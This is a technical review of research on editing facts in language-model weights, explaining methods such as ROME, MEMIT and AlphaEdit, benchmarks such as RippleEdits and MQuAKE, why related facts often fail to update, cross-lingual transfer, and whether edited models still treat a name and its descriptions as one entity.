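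Hase and colleagues generated 204 million tokens of text in a simple formal language, based on 100,000 facts from Wikidata. A typical sentence consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "educated at" and a university. Some relations depend on others. For example, the generating program picks a person's occupation partly according to where they studied, using the proportions found in Wikidata. The text is noisy, so the same person may have different occupations in different sentences, but the most frequent one is always the most probable one. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on this text, and it memorized more than 90% of the facts.

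The ideal believer is a statistical model that counts sentences. For a subject s and relation r, let n(o) be the number of sentences that give o as the object. The believer starts with one imaginary observation of every possible object, so its probability for o is

p(o | s, r) = (1 + n(o)) / Σ (1 + n(o′)),

where the sum runs over all possible objects o′. An edit counts as a new observation with a large weight, either 1,000 sentences or the smallest number that makes the new object at least 95% probable. To take invented figures, suppose there are 100 possible universities and 20 sentences that all place a woman at the same one. After an edit of weight 1,000 in favour of another university, the believer's probability for the new one is 1,001/1,120, or about 89%.

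To get a probability for her occupation, the believer considers each university in turn. It multiplies the probability that she went there by the share of people from that university who have the occupation, and adds up the results:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | university) × p(university | person).

One of the edits moves Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University. In the artificial world, this changes her most probable occupation from "Hollywood producer" to "politician". Hase and colleagues made 5,000 edits like this by fine-tuning the model, limiting the change in each edited weight matrix to rank one. They cite work that found this kind of update competitive with ROME.

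The edits themselves succeeded every time. Some should also have changed the most probable answer to a dependent question, such as Coates's occupation. On those questions, the language model agreed with the ideal believer 97% of the time before the edit and 1% afterwards. The average difference between its probabilities for these answers and the ideal ones grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

The edits left most of what else the model had learned undisturbed. Over all the edits, including those that shouldn't have changed the dependent answer, agreement on dependent facts fell only from 93% to 76%, so most answers that should have stayed the same did. Accuracy on facts about other subjects hardly changed. In this experiment, an edit looks much more like an isolated change to one answer than it does in RippleEdits, where weight edits damaged many facts about the same entity. The experiments differ in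 model, training text and editing method, and it is hard to say which difference explains the results.

The edited model also did not assign a high probability to the statement that its new fact "is true". This is weaker evidence about editing, because the model apparently never learned what "true", "not" and "or" mean in the formal language, and its probabilities for such sentences were incoherent even before the edits. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better on their tests. Theirs had 83 million parameters and was trained only on formal sentences, so it had little opportunity to learn how people reason from new information.

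The ideal believer, like the rules of RippleEdits, takes the subject's identity for granted. It groups sentences by the subject's name, so it counts a sentence about Coates's new university together with the old ones. It cannot conclude that there might be two women called Grace Stone Coates, one a Hollywood producer and the other a graduate of San Salvador University. A person who read the two facts in different newspapers might consider that possibility.

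### Later benchmarks and methods

The newer tests of related facts have mostly used models that are small by current standards. The largest has eight billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the GPT-3 model that Cohen and colleagues tested with prompts, and none is a reasoning model. These tests show whether editing methods have improved for models of this size, but they don't directly show how the most capable models of 2026 would respond to an edit.

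MQuAKE, a benchmark that appeared at about the same time as RippleEdits, consists of questions that depend on a chain of facts. For example, a new American president changes the right answer to "Who is the spouse of the U.S. President?" Cohen and colleagues call this kind of consequence composition in RippleEdits, and they note that MQuAKE tests no other kind. The MQuAKE-T portion contains 1,825 cases based on real changes in the world.

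In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) use a program that takes questions from MQuAKE-T and another benchmark, collects triples about the entities from the database DBpedia, and searches the triples for regularities that can serve as logical rules. A language model then writes new questions from the rules. Using three versions of GPT-2, they report a gap of up to 24 points between scores on edited facts and scores on entailed ones.

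The gap is hard to interpret. The fine-tuning method that produced it scored 24.58 out of 100 on the edited facts, measured by word overlap with the expected answer, and 0.45 on the entailed facts. The low score on the edited facts means that most of the edits probably failed, and a failed edit can't change the facts that follow from it. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding failed edits.

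Some of the mined rules are also doubtful. One example changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from the United Kingdom to Australia and requires her husband's nationality to change too, although many married couples have different nationalities. In another, a rule about pages that share a thumbnail image produces a question about Carl Sagan's occupation. Editing a separate fact about Sagan should not change the answer.

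In the same study, Knowledge Neurons, a method that changes individual units in the network, scored 1.34 on edited facts and 14.26 on entailed ones with the same model. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generalizes well. More likely, the model could answer many of the "entailed" questions without the edit, since a model that hasn't absorbed an edit can hardly derive consequences from it.

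In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) use RippleEdits to compare their method of the same name with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. SUIT confines a weight change to directions that matter for the entity and attribute being edited. AlphaEdit restricts an edit so that a sample of existing knowledge stays intact. The table gives the scores as percentages for 100 single edits to popular entities.

| Group | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
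|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Compositionality I | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality II | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 7.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

Park and colleagues use LLaMA3 8B, GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B, but they don't specify in their appendix on RippleEdits which of these models the scores come from. The results for the two newer methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT, are much like those from 2023. The edited fact carries over to other names for the entity, and the entity's other objects are preserved, but only a fifth to a quarter of the logical consequences appear. AlphaEdit and SUIT keep more of the unrelated facts about the entity than MEMIT does, but they still lose 40% to 50% of them.

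Two results need caution. All three methods scored zero on compositionality II, where MEMIT on GPT-2 scored 21.2% in 2023. The zeros could mean that the edits never affect answers to such questions, but they could also come from too few usable queries or a scoring fault. MEMIT's 13.1% on aliasing is far below anything in the original study. Its preservation score is even lower, which suggests that the edits damaged the model generally rather than only failing to carry over to other names.

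In the same paper, the results depend heavily on how the test is scored. After 5,000 edits to LLaMA3, Park and colleagues checked facts about other subjects, which should not have changed. In one common test, the model passes if it gives the correct old answer a higher probability than the object that the edit introduced. By this test, AlphaEdit preserved 61.7% of the facts. When the model had to generate the correct answer, the figure was 12.8%. For SUIT, the two figures were 83.2% and 19.5%. The probability test compares only two candidates, so a model can pass it and still generate a different answer.

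*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026) reports a preliminary analysis of five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, they changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and corrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The paper proposes a method that plans the new values for a whole group of related facts together before changing the weights, and skips an edit when the plan seems unlikely to work.

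The main comparison covers 839 edits to popular entities on Qwen2.5 1.5B, GPT-J and LLaMA3 8B. On LLaMA3, the older methods scored between 53.8% and 63.1% on logical generalization, and the new method scored 72.1%. The new method also did best on relation specificity, with 72.4%. These figures are far higher than those of Park and colleagues, but the procedures differ. Here the edits accumulate in the same model in batches of ten, while Park and colleagues made single edits. This may partly explain why the subject aliasing (SA) score is only between 53.2% and 76.5% across all models and methods, when it was close to perfect in 2023.

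In this procedure, every method also writes into the weights a set of related facts that should change with the edited fact. If Prince gets a new sibling, Carminowe, an editor might also directly install the fact that Carminowe's sibling is Prince. A correct answer about Carminowe's sibling then shows that the second edit worked, but not whether the first would have led to the same answer. Enough such edits could give a model consistent answers about Prince even if it stored each of them separately.

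## How an edit changes the weights, and why related facts often do not follow

Most of the methods in those tests are ROME or build on it. ROME adds a small correction to one weight matrix in the model. The formula for the correction is short enough to work through by hand, and it shows which other answers an edit is likely to disturb. Research on how models combine two facts helps explain why answers that should change with an edit often do not.

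### Finding a place to edit

Each layer of a GPT-style model contains an attention component, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. To choose which component to edit, Meng and colleagues ran an experiment they called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for a subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer, then restored internal states one at a time and measured how much of the lost probability each one recovered.

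Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points on average. At that token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. These results are the main evidence for the claim that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

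However, restoring the output of one MLP made almost no difference, so the figure for MLPs comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. The information seems to build up over several layers, while ROME edits only one. The unedited layers still add what they added before, and the new value has to outweigh it. ROME also takes its key from the last token of a name, which isn't always the important one. When the model located the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the state at "Mitsubishi" mattered and the state at "Electric" hardly did.

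It is also unclear how well causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. In tests by Meng and colleagues, edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best when made in the middle layers, as tracing had suggested. But *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found tracing to be a poor guide to where edits succeed. If edits can succeed at layers where tracing finds little effect, a successful edit doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact at that layer.

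### From a name to a new value

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the vector for a token into a key k. The second, W, turns the key into a value v = Wk, which the model adds to the token's vector. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, ROME changes only the W in layer 18.

ROME changes the value that W returns for the subject's averaged key, k\*. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Tower" can depend only on the text up to that word and is the same in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower has a height of". The edit therefore changes what W contributes to any sentence that continues from the name, whether the sentence is about location or height. This may be why weight edits damaged so many unrelated facts about the same entity in RippleEdits.

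ROME then searches for a new value v\*. The weights stay fixed during the search. An optimization program tries out vectors z in place of the MLP's output at the last token of the name, and looks for the z that minimizes

L(z) = average of [−log P_z(Rome | opening + prompt)] + λ · KL(P_z ‖ P).

Here P_z stands for the model's probabilities with z in place and P for its original ones. The average runs over random openings, and the number λ sets how much the second term counts. The first term falls as "Rome" becomes more likely. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

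KL(P_z ‖ P) = Σ P_z(t) log(P_z(t) / P(t)),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. It is zero when the two sets are the same. ROME calculates it for a prompt of the form "[subject] is a", in this case "Eiffel Tower is a".

Meng and colleagues include this second term to help preserve the model's understanding of the subject's "essence". If the unedited model continues the prompt with words like "landmark" or "tower", the edited one should too. The constraint is much weaker than the word "essence" suggests, since it covers a single prompt about what kind of thing the subject is. A different tower, built in Rome by another firm in another century, would fit the same continuations. The term gives the edited model some protection against describing the Eiffel Tower as a railway station, but very little against describing it as some other tower. (Whether belonging to a kind is essential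 to a thing is a question for philosophers, and the formula doesn't depend on the answer.)

An edit sometimes changes even what kind of thing the model describes. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift" and note that it is hard to detect with a score but easier to notice when reading the text. They edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland using constrained fine-tuning, a simpler method without the essence term. The model then described the island as a campus that houses the University of Edinburgh's medical school. Drift can also occur with ROME. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one continuation described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, while another still described a game studio developing it.

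### The change to the matrix

The last step is to change W so that it returns v\* for k\* while disturbing other values as little as possible. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys already in use, and let C = KKᵀ. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys that the model computes while processing Wikipedia articles. If W was the best fit to the old keys and values, measured by squared error, then the best fit that also satisfies Ŵk\* = v\* is

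Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, which gives it rank one and gives the method its name. For any other key k, the formula can be rearranged as

Ŵk = Wk + a(k) · (v\* − Wk\*), where a(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The number a(k) is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that the edit does not affect. For a key with a(k) between 0 and 1, the edit adds that fraction of the same vector, the difference between the subject's new value and its old one.

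A toy case with two dimensions makes this concrete. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key initially returns itself. The edited key is k\* = (1, 0) and its new value is v\* = (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

Ŵ = [0 0; 1 1],

with the rows separated by a semicolon. It has the following effect on three keys.

| Key | a(k) | Value before | Value after |
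|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to the edited key, so its value stays the same. The key (0.8, 0.6) is similar to the edited key, so its value changes by 80% as much.

Suppose that (1, 0) is the key for "Eiffel Tower" and (0.8, 0.6) is the key for another name. The editor wants the spillover if that name is an alias, such as "La Tour Eiffel", but it is damage if the name is "Tokyo Tower". The formula treats both cases alike because it depends only on how similar the keys are, not on whether the names refer to the same entity. ROME therefore edits a region in the space of keys, and whether that region corresponds to one entity depends on how the model's keys were arranged in training.

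With real models the spillover to other entities is often small, partly because C⁻¹ reduces it for keys that are common in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues tested subjects that share a property with the edited one, such as the Louvre, which is in the same city as the Eiffel Tower. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one in 78.1% of cases, and after ROME edits it did so in 75.4%. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, find that an edit tends to disturb facts whose internal representations are similar to the edited fact's, as the toy case would suggest. (By "ripple effect" they mean only the unwanted changes.) In their tests, a single ROME edit had little effect on how well the model predicted other facts, but fifty ROME edits made those predictions much worse.

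### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit change

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-2 XL, Cao and colleagues applied MEMIT to layers 13 to 17 and ROME to layer 17 alone. In tests by Wang and colleagues, fifty MEMIT edits did far less damage than fifty ROME edits.

AlphaEdit requires selected keys to keep their values exactly, whereas ROME only tries to keep the total disturbance small. AlphaEdit puts the keys for knowledge that should survive into a matrix K₀ and allows only changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0. Protecting those keys can cause larger changes to the values of others. If the toy edit had to leave (0.8, 0.6) exactly as it was and still send (1, 0) to (0, 1), it would have to send (0, 1) to roughly (1.33, −0.33), a considerable change to a value that ROME left alone. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid this, but a fact whose key isn't in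 K₀ is not guaranteed to be preserved.

The same geometry creates a problem for related facts that should change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* groups edits to GPT-J by how close the edited key is to the keys of related facts. Related facts changed correctly most often when their keys were moderately close. When the keys were very close, the success rate could fall again, particularly where the facts needed different new answers. Facts that should have stayed the same were damaged more the closer their keys were to the edited key. These are correlations, but they fit the formula for ROME, in which a nearby key receives part of the change that leads to "Rome". If the related fact's new answer should be "Italy", that change may push it towards the wrong answer.

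### Questions that take two steps

The edited value still has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Cao and colleagues broke down the probability of each answer into contributions from different components, before and after an edit. In all four methods they compared (ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context edits), attention in the middle and later layers provided most of the new support for the edited answer, while attention and MLPs together reduced support for the old one. An edit can therefore succeed by outweighing the old fact without removing it everywhere the model stores it.

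Some questions could reach those other places without using the edited value. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how unedited models complete sentences like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first step leads to John Lennon, whom the paper calls the bridge entity, and the second leads to Yoko Ono. The study removed questions that the model could answer by a shortcut, for example by giving "Yoko Ono" even when the prompt left out the performer and read "The spouse of Imagine is".

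To find out where each step happens, they took an internal state from the model and inserted it into another prompt, made up of names followed by short descriptions. If the model then generated "John Lennon", they counted the state as encoding him. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, Lennon first appeared at around layer 9 on average, at the end of the words "the performer of Imagine". Ono first appeared at around layer 16, at the last token of the prompt. These averages are for questions the model answered correctly, and include only the cases where the method could decode an entity (56% for the first step and 73% for the second).

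Biran and colleagues also looked at questions where a model could do each step separately but failed to combine them. They suspected that the first step sometimes finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second. To test this, they took a state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue. Across six models, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures. A question counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations, so the figures don't measure how often a working combination could be found in advance. They are still good evidence that many models have both facts but fail to combine them.

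These experiments did not use edited models, but they suggest what happens after an edit. Take the prompt "The tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 fair is in the city of". The model has to first identify the Eiffel Tower and then retrieve its location. Cao and colleagues applied ROME to layer 5 of LLaMA 2 7B. If the model identifies the tower from the description only at around layer 9, then layer 5 has no key resembling the one for "Eiffel Tower" when it processes the prompt, so W would not return the new value. The location would come from later layers, which the edit didn't change.

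*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) also concludes from its experiments that models retrieve the facts for later steps of a multi-step question from deeper MLP layers, which the usual edits leave unchanged. It proposes IFMET, a method that edits both shallow and deep layers, and reports much better results on these questions.

A comparison by Cao and colleagues gives the explanation more mixed support. They tested 73 edits with compositionality II questions, which start from another entity and lead to the edited one. ROME and MEMIT scored 0% on GPT-2 XL and at most 4% on LLaMA 2 7B. Their own method, MEGA, leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts internal states in the middle and later layers when a prompt seems relevant to the edit. It scored 45% and 25% on the same two models, as one might expect if the older methods edit layers that are too early.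 But in-context edits, which aren't tied to any one layer, also scored 0% on both models. Editing the wrong layer can't explain those failures, so something else, perhaps the difficulty of the questions or the scoring, must account for part of the result.

A different problem arises when the edited fact is the first of two steps. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" contains the tower's name, so the model uses the edited value. But ROME chose that value because it makes the model print "Rome", and the search doesn't require the resulting states to lead later layers to "Italy".

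*CaKE* (2025), short for circuit-aware editing, addresses this by training the edited model on questions in which the new fact is one step of the reasoning. One test edit changes the citizenship of the baseball player Eddie Mathews from the United States to the United Kingdom. On a follow-up question whose answer should then be "London", the model answered correctly after editing with CaKE, but answered "Moscow" after MEMIT and "Birmingham" after AlphaEdit. The internal signal for the intermediate entity was also clearly stronger with CaKE than with the other two methods.

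CaKE trained the model only on two-step questions, but the model's answers also improved on longer ones, regardless of where in the chain the edited fact came. The gains were greatest on four-step questions, which IFMET, designed for two steps, handled poorly. This suggests that CaKE does more than add a few extra answers, and it shows that a model can use an edited fact in further reasoning if training gives it practice in doing so.

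### Facts stored in one direction

A model that learns "A is B" often fails to produce A when prompted about B. This failure, called the reversal curse, affects ordinary training as well as editing. Meng and colleagues note that GPT models store "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

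ROME's formula helps explain why related facts often do not follow. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome changes the value for the tower's key. A prompt that begins with "The most famous iron tower in Rome" doesn't contain the tower's name, and if the keys for its words are nearly perpendicular to the tower's key, the edit hardly changes the values for those words. Similarly, the edit that makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince changes the value for "Prince", but a question about Carminowe's siblings uses the key for "Carminowe".

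This probably explains some of the low scores on logical generalization in RippleEdits. It can't explain all of them, because GPT-3 also did badly on those questions when the new fact was in its prompt. The model can read a fact in its prompt directly, so the direction in which its weights store facts should matter much less.

### Facts stored close together or far apart

Another explanation is that an edit spreads to related facts only if the model stores them in similar places. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measure this with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the probability changes as that weight increases. Let x be the original fact and y a related one, with questions q and answers a. Their measure is the cosine of the angle between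 the two gradients:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

Changing the weights by a small step of size η along the gradient of P(x), the probability of fact x, changes P(y), the probability of fact y, by about η ∇P(x) · ∇P(y). If the two gradients are perpendicular, P(y) stays almost the same. Two facts with similar gradients should therefore change together, whether or not they are logically connected.

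Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, then tested the related facts in RippleEdits. The more similar the gradients for the edited fact and a related fact, the more likely the related fact was to change correctly, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The data fell into two clusters, which they think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. A difference between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if gradient similarity predicts little within each one, so 0.85 probably overstates how well it predicts whether a particular related fact will change correctly. Qin and colleagues also say that they have shown correlation, not causation.

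After Qin and colleagues edited models to make Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original statement and its negation were very similar, so raising the probability of one also raised the probability of the other. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked about his language. The gradient for that answer was much closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. When they edited a bilingual model in one language and tested it in another, the gradients in the two languages had almost no similarity, and the new fact seldom carried over.

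*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* uses a simpler measure to study which facts change when they shouldn't. It takes the model's internal state at the last token of each subject's name, from a single middle layer, and compares the states for two facts. It then measures how much an edit to one fact shifts the model's predictions about the other. Across five editing methods and three models, the similarity between states had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the shift, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. Each test used 1,000 pairs of facts chosen to cover a wide range of shifts, which tends to make correlations higher than in a random sample.

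*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* appears to conflict with Qin and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and changes in facts that should have stayed the same. But Qin and colleagues measured whether the probability of the right answer went up or down, while *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* measures the size of the shift in either direction. An edit could disturb all the facts stored near it, making some right answers more likely and others less likely.

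*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* compares states that the model computes before it reads past the name, so the state is also the same for any two facts whose prompts begin with the same name. By this measure, the Eiffel Tower's height and city overlap completely, while the country of "the tower built for the 1889 fair" may be far from both. An edit to the city would then be likely to disturb the height, which should stay the same, and to miss the country, which should change.

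### How much a missing ripple counts as evidence

Suppose an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the prompt uses the tower's name, but places "the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 fair" in Paris. The model may now represent two towers, or it may still represent one, with the edit having changed only one of the places from which it retrieves the tower's location. If the model identifies the tower from the description only after the edited layer, we should expect the old answer in either case.

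Suppose, using invented figures, that an edited model would fail such a question 90% of the time if it still represented one tower and 95% of the time if it represented two. A failure then multiplies the odds in favour of two towers by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who began with even odds would now think two towers 51% likely. A thousand such failures wouldn't help much more, because they would share a cause and so wouldn't be independent evidence.

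The unedited models that Biran and colleagues tested sometimes gave the right performer of "Imagine" and the right spouse of John Lennon, but failed when one question combined the two. It would be strange to conclude from this that the models represented the singer and the husband as two different people. The same kind of failure in an edited model is therefore not enough to show such a split without further argument.

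If a model fails a question because the edited value never reaches the computation that answers it, the failure is weak evidence that the entity has changed. But when a model describes *Sonic Drift 2* as an office standard, the edit has probably altered the vector that the game's name retrieves. This explanation concerns the representation of the entity itself, and is compatible with the view that the representation no longer stands for the game.

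A philosopher could also object to separating routing from representation. On a functional view, a state represents a thing partly because of how the system uses it. A model represents the Eiffel Tower as one thing only if what it stores under the name is available when it processes a description of the tower, and vice versa. If new information under the name never affects answers about "the tower built for the 1889 fair", the model lacks the connection needed to represent the two as one tower. The routing failure would then be part of lacking a single representation, rather than merely an obstacle to using one.

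The problem with this reply is that many of the connections were missing before the edit. If a model needs all of them to represent something as a single entity, then few unedited models represent anything that way, and ROME can hardly have destroyed a representation that didn't exist. Requiring only some of the connections avoids this problem, but then we need to specify which ones matter.

It also needs evidence that the edit removed a connection that used to work. A correct answer before the edit isn't enough, because the model may have memorized that answer and given it without first identifying the tower. Biran and colleagues' method of decoding internal states could show whether the description led to a state for the Eiffel Tower before the edit and whether it still does afterwards. ROME changes only one weight matrix, so the description may well lead to the same state as before and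 from there to Paris, while the name now leads to Rome.

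## Whether a name, its aliases and its descriptions still pick out one thing

An edited model may place "the Eiffel Tower" in Rome and "the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 fair" in Paris. Concluding that the model now has two towers requires evidence that the name and the description no longer refer to the same tower in the model, and most ripple tests provide little such evidence.

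### Which ripple tests bear on identity

Two of the six groups of queries in RippleEdits change how the question refers to the edited entity. Subject aliasing uses another name, and compositionality II uses a description. For example, one question asks about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The model gives the edited answer only if it connects that description to the man the edit was about, so a failure is at least relevant to identity.

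The other groups mostly don't test whether two expressions refer to the same thing. A model can identify Prince correctly and still fail to combine his new sibling with that sibling's profession when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings. It can also fail to infer that Prince is the new sibling's sibling. Preservation and relation specificity use the original name throughout and check whether other facts survived the edit. Losing those facts may matter to a theory on which descriptions determine what a name refers to, but it doesn't show whether two expressions still refer to the same thing.

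Cohen and colleagues' formal definition of the aliasing test is a little careless on this point. It refers to "other entities e′ that are aliases of e", but if e′ really were another entity, its siblings would not have to change when Prince's did.

An edited model can respond very differently to an entity's names and its descriptions. Cao and colleagues found that after edits with ROME, LLaMA 2 7B gave the new answer to 73% of aliasing queries, but to only 4% of queries that reached the entity through a description. Part of this gap is unrelated to identity, because a description adds a reasoning step, and an alias often shares words with the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does with "Prince". A fairer comparison would use aliases that share no words with the original name, and descriptions that the model has been shown to match to the right name.

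In-context edits in the same experiment scored 93% on the edited fact but only 5% on aliasing. These edits don't change the weights, so they left in place any connection the weights contained between "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson". A model can therefore do badly on aliasing without having lost that connection.

### Informal tests from 2022

*But is it really in Rome?* tested edited models in late 2022, mostly GPT-2, so its results are now dated. It prompted the model with many edited facts in reverse, and each time the model answered as if it had never been edited. Some of the other results rest on a single continuation. The tests are still useful because they vary the description in ways that the benchmarks don't.

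After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with the Colosseum, and the same sentence about Paris with the Eiffel Tower. These results do not clearly show that the name and the description no longer pick out the same thing, because each description includes a city, the attribute that the edit changes. The Colosseum answer shows only that the model did not infer the tower's name from its new location, since "the famous tower in Rome" did not fit the Eiffel Tower before the edit. "The famous tower in Paris" did fit it, but a fully consistent edited model would stop using that description for the Eiffel Tower.

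A later version of *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) has a larger test of reversed questions, in which the prompt gives the new fact. On 1,000 of these questions, LLaMA-3 8B answered with the new fact nearly half the time. When it failed, it mostly gave the old answer.

Descriptions of people make a cleaner test. "The founder of Amazon" does not mention a language, and changing Jeff Bezos's mother tongue does not suggest that someone else founded the company. The post's author edited the model to change his mother tongue from English to French. The edited model answered French every time the prompt used the name "Jeff Bezos", and various continuations said he was born in Paris or Quebec. It answered Spanish when the prompt used "the founder of Amazon" instead.

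Spanish is an odd answer for either side to explain. If the description still led to the unedited information about Bezos, the model should have answered English. Perhaps the model never connected the description with anyone in particular. The post doesn't give the model's answer for "the founder of Amazon" before the edit, so we can't tell whether the edit broke an existing link between the name and the description.

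Another test in the post does compare the model's answers before and after the edit. It changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. After the edit, the model answered English only when the prompt included her name. For "the lead actress from the film 'The Earrings of Madame de'", it answered French both before and after. But a model that couldn't identify the actress could still guess French from the film's title.

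After an edit replaced cow's milk with cow's dung as the source of "cheese", GPT-2's text about "fromage", the French word for cheese, did not change. The same kind of edit did affect words for particular cheeses, such as "cheddar" and "feta". Editing "cheddar" even shifted the model's probabilities for "cheese" more than those for "cheddar". The edits therefore affected words for different things but not another word for the same thing, which fits ROME's formula, in which spillover depends on how similar the keys are. However, GPT-2 had learned almost entirely from English text and may never have connected "fromage" with cheese.

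One continuation is hard to reconcile with the view that the model keeps two towers apart. Given the sentence about the famous tower in Paris, the edited model once named the Eiffel Tower and added, "It's in Rome." A person who said this would be contradicting himself about one tower, because "it" refers back to the tower in Paris. The likely explanation is that the edited value affected what came next once the name was in the text, but the model still went from the description to the name and then to Rome.

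### Edits in one language, questions in another

Translation is a better version of the "fromage" test, because newer models learn from text in many languages. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in English and tested them in four other languages. The table shows how often, as a percentage of cases, the edited Llama-3.1-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on CounterFact.

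| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.0 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 50.8 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.6 |

AlphaEdit's edits carried over well to German and much less well to the other languages. These results call for caution because ROME did better in German than in English, the language of the edits, which transfer from English can't explain. The measure only compares the new answer with the old one, so where the model was never confident of the old answer, the new one can score higher even if the edit had little effect. AlphaEdit's scores in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese may therefore overstate how much of the edit carried over.

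Verma and colleagues explain the losses with the same fraction a(k) that determines ROME's spillover. They take k from the translated fact, so a(k) is the share of the English change that the translated fact receives. This share peaks at about 0.4 for German names, near layer 12, but stays below 0.08 at every layer for Hindi and Urdu names.

A second obstacle would remain even if the keys matched. Let r₁ be the change in value that the English edit writes, and r₂ the change that would produce the new answer in Hindi. The English edit delivers a·r₁, where a is the fraction for the Hindi key. If r₂ is split into a part γr₁ along r₁ and a part r⊥ perpendicular to it, the relative error is

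‖r₂ − a·r₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − a)² + ‖r⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖².

In a toy case where r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8), setting a = 0.4 gives an error of 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. The best value, a = 0.6, only reduces the error to 0.64, because no multiple of r₁ can supply the part of r₂ that is perpendicular to r₁. Verma and colleagues found large perpendicular parts in both models they studied. When they trained a model to bring the keys of different languages closer together, the value of a rose substantially, but transfer improved only partly.

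Some of the difference between r₁ and r₂ must come from the language of the answer, because r₁ has to make the model print "Rome" in English and r₂ has to make it print the Hindi word. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that the English and Hindi names lead to separate representations of the tower. Verma and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models' representations of subjects and relations largely carry over between languages.

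For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 false facts about subjects from Chinese history, literature and other fields, first in Chinese and then in English. They used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits at once to Llama3-8B. Edits in Chinese scored 63% on Chinese questions and 20% on English ones. Edits in English scored 75% on English questions and 44% on Chinese ones.

Even the low scores probably overstate the transfer. Scoring is token by token, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit. With another method, PMET, the same model scored about 20% in English and 42% to 43% in Chinese, whichever language the edits were in. The scores of 20% and 44% with MEMIT may therefore be what the model gets when an edit has no effect.

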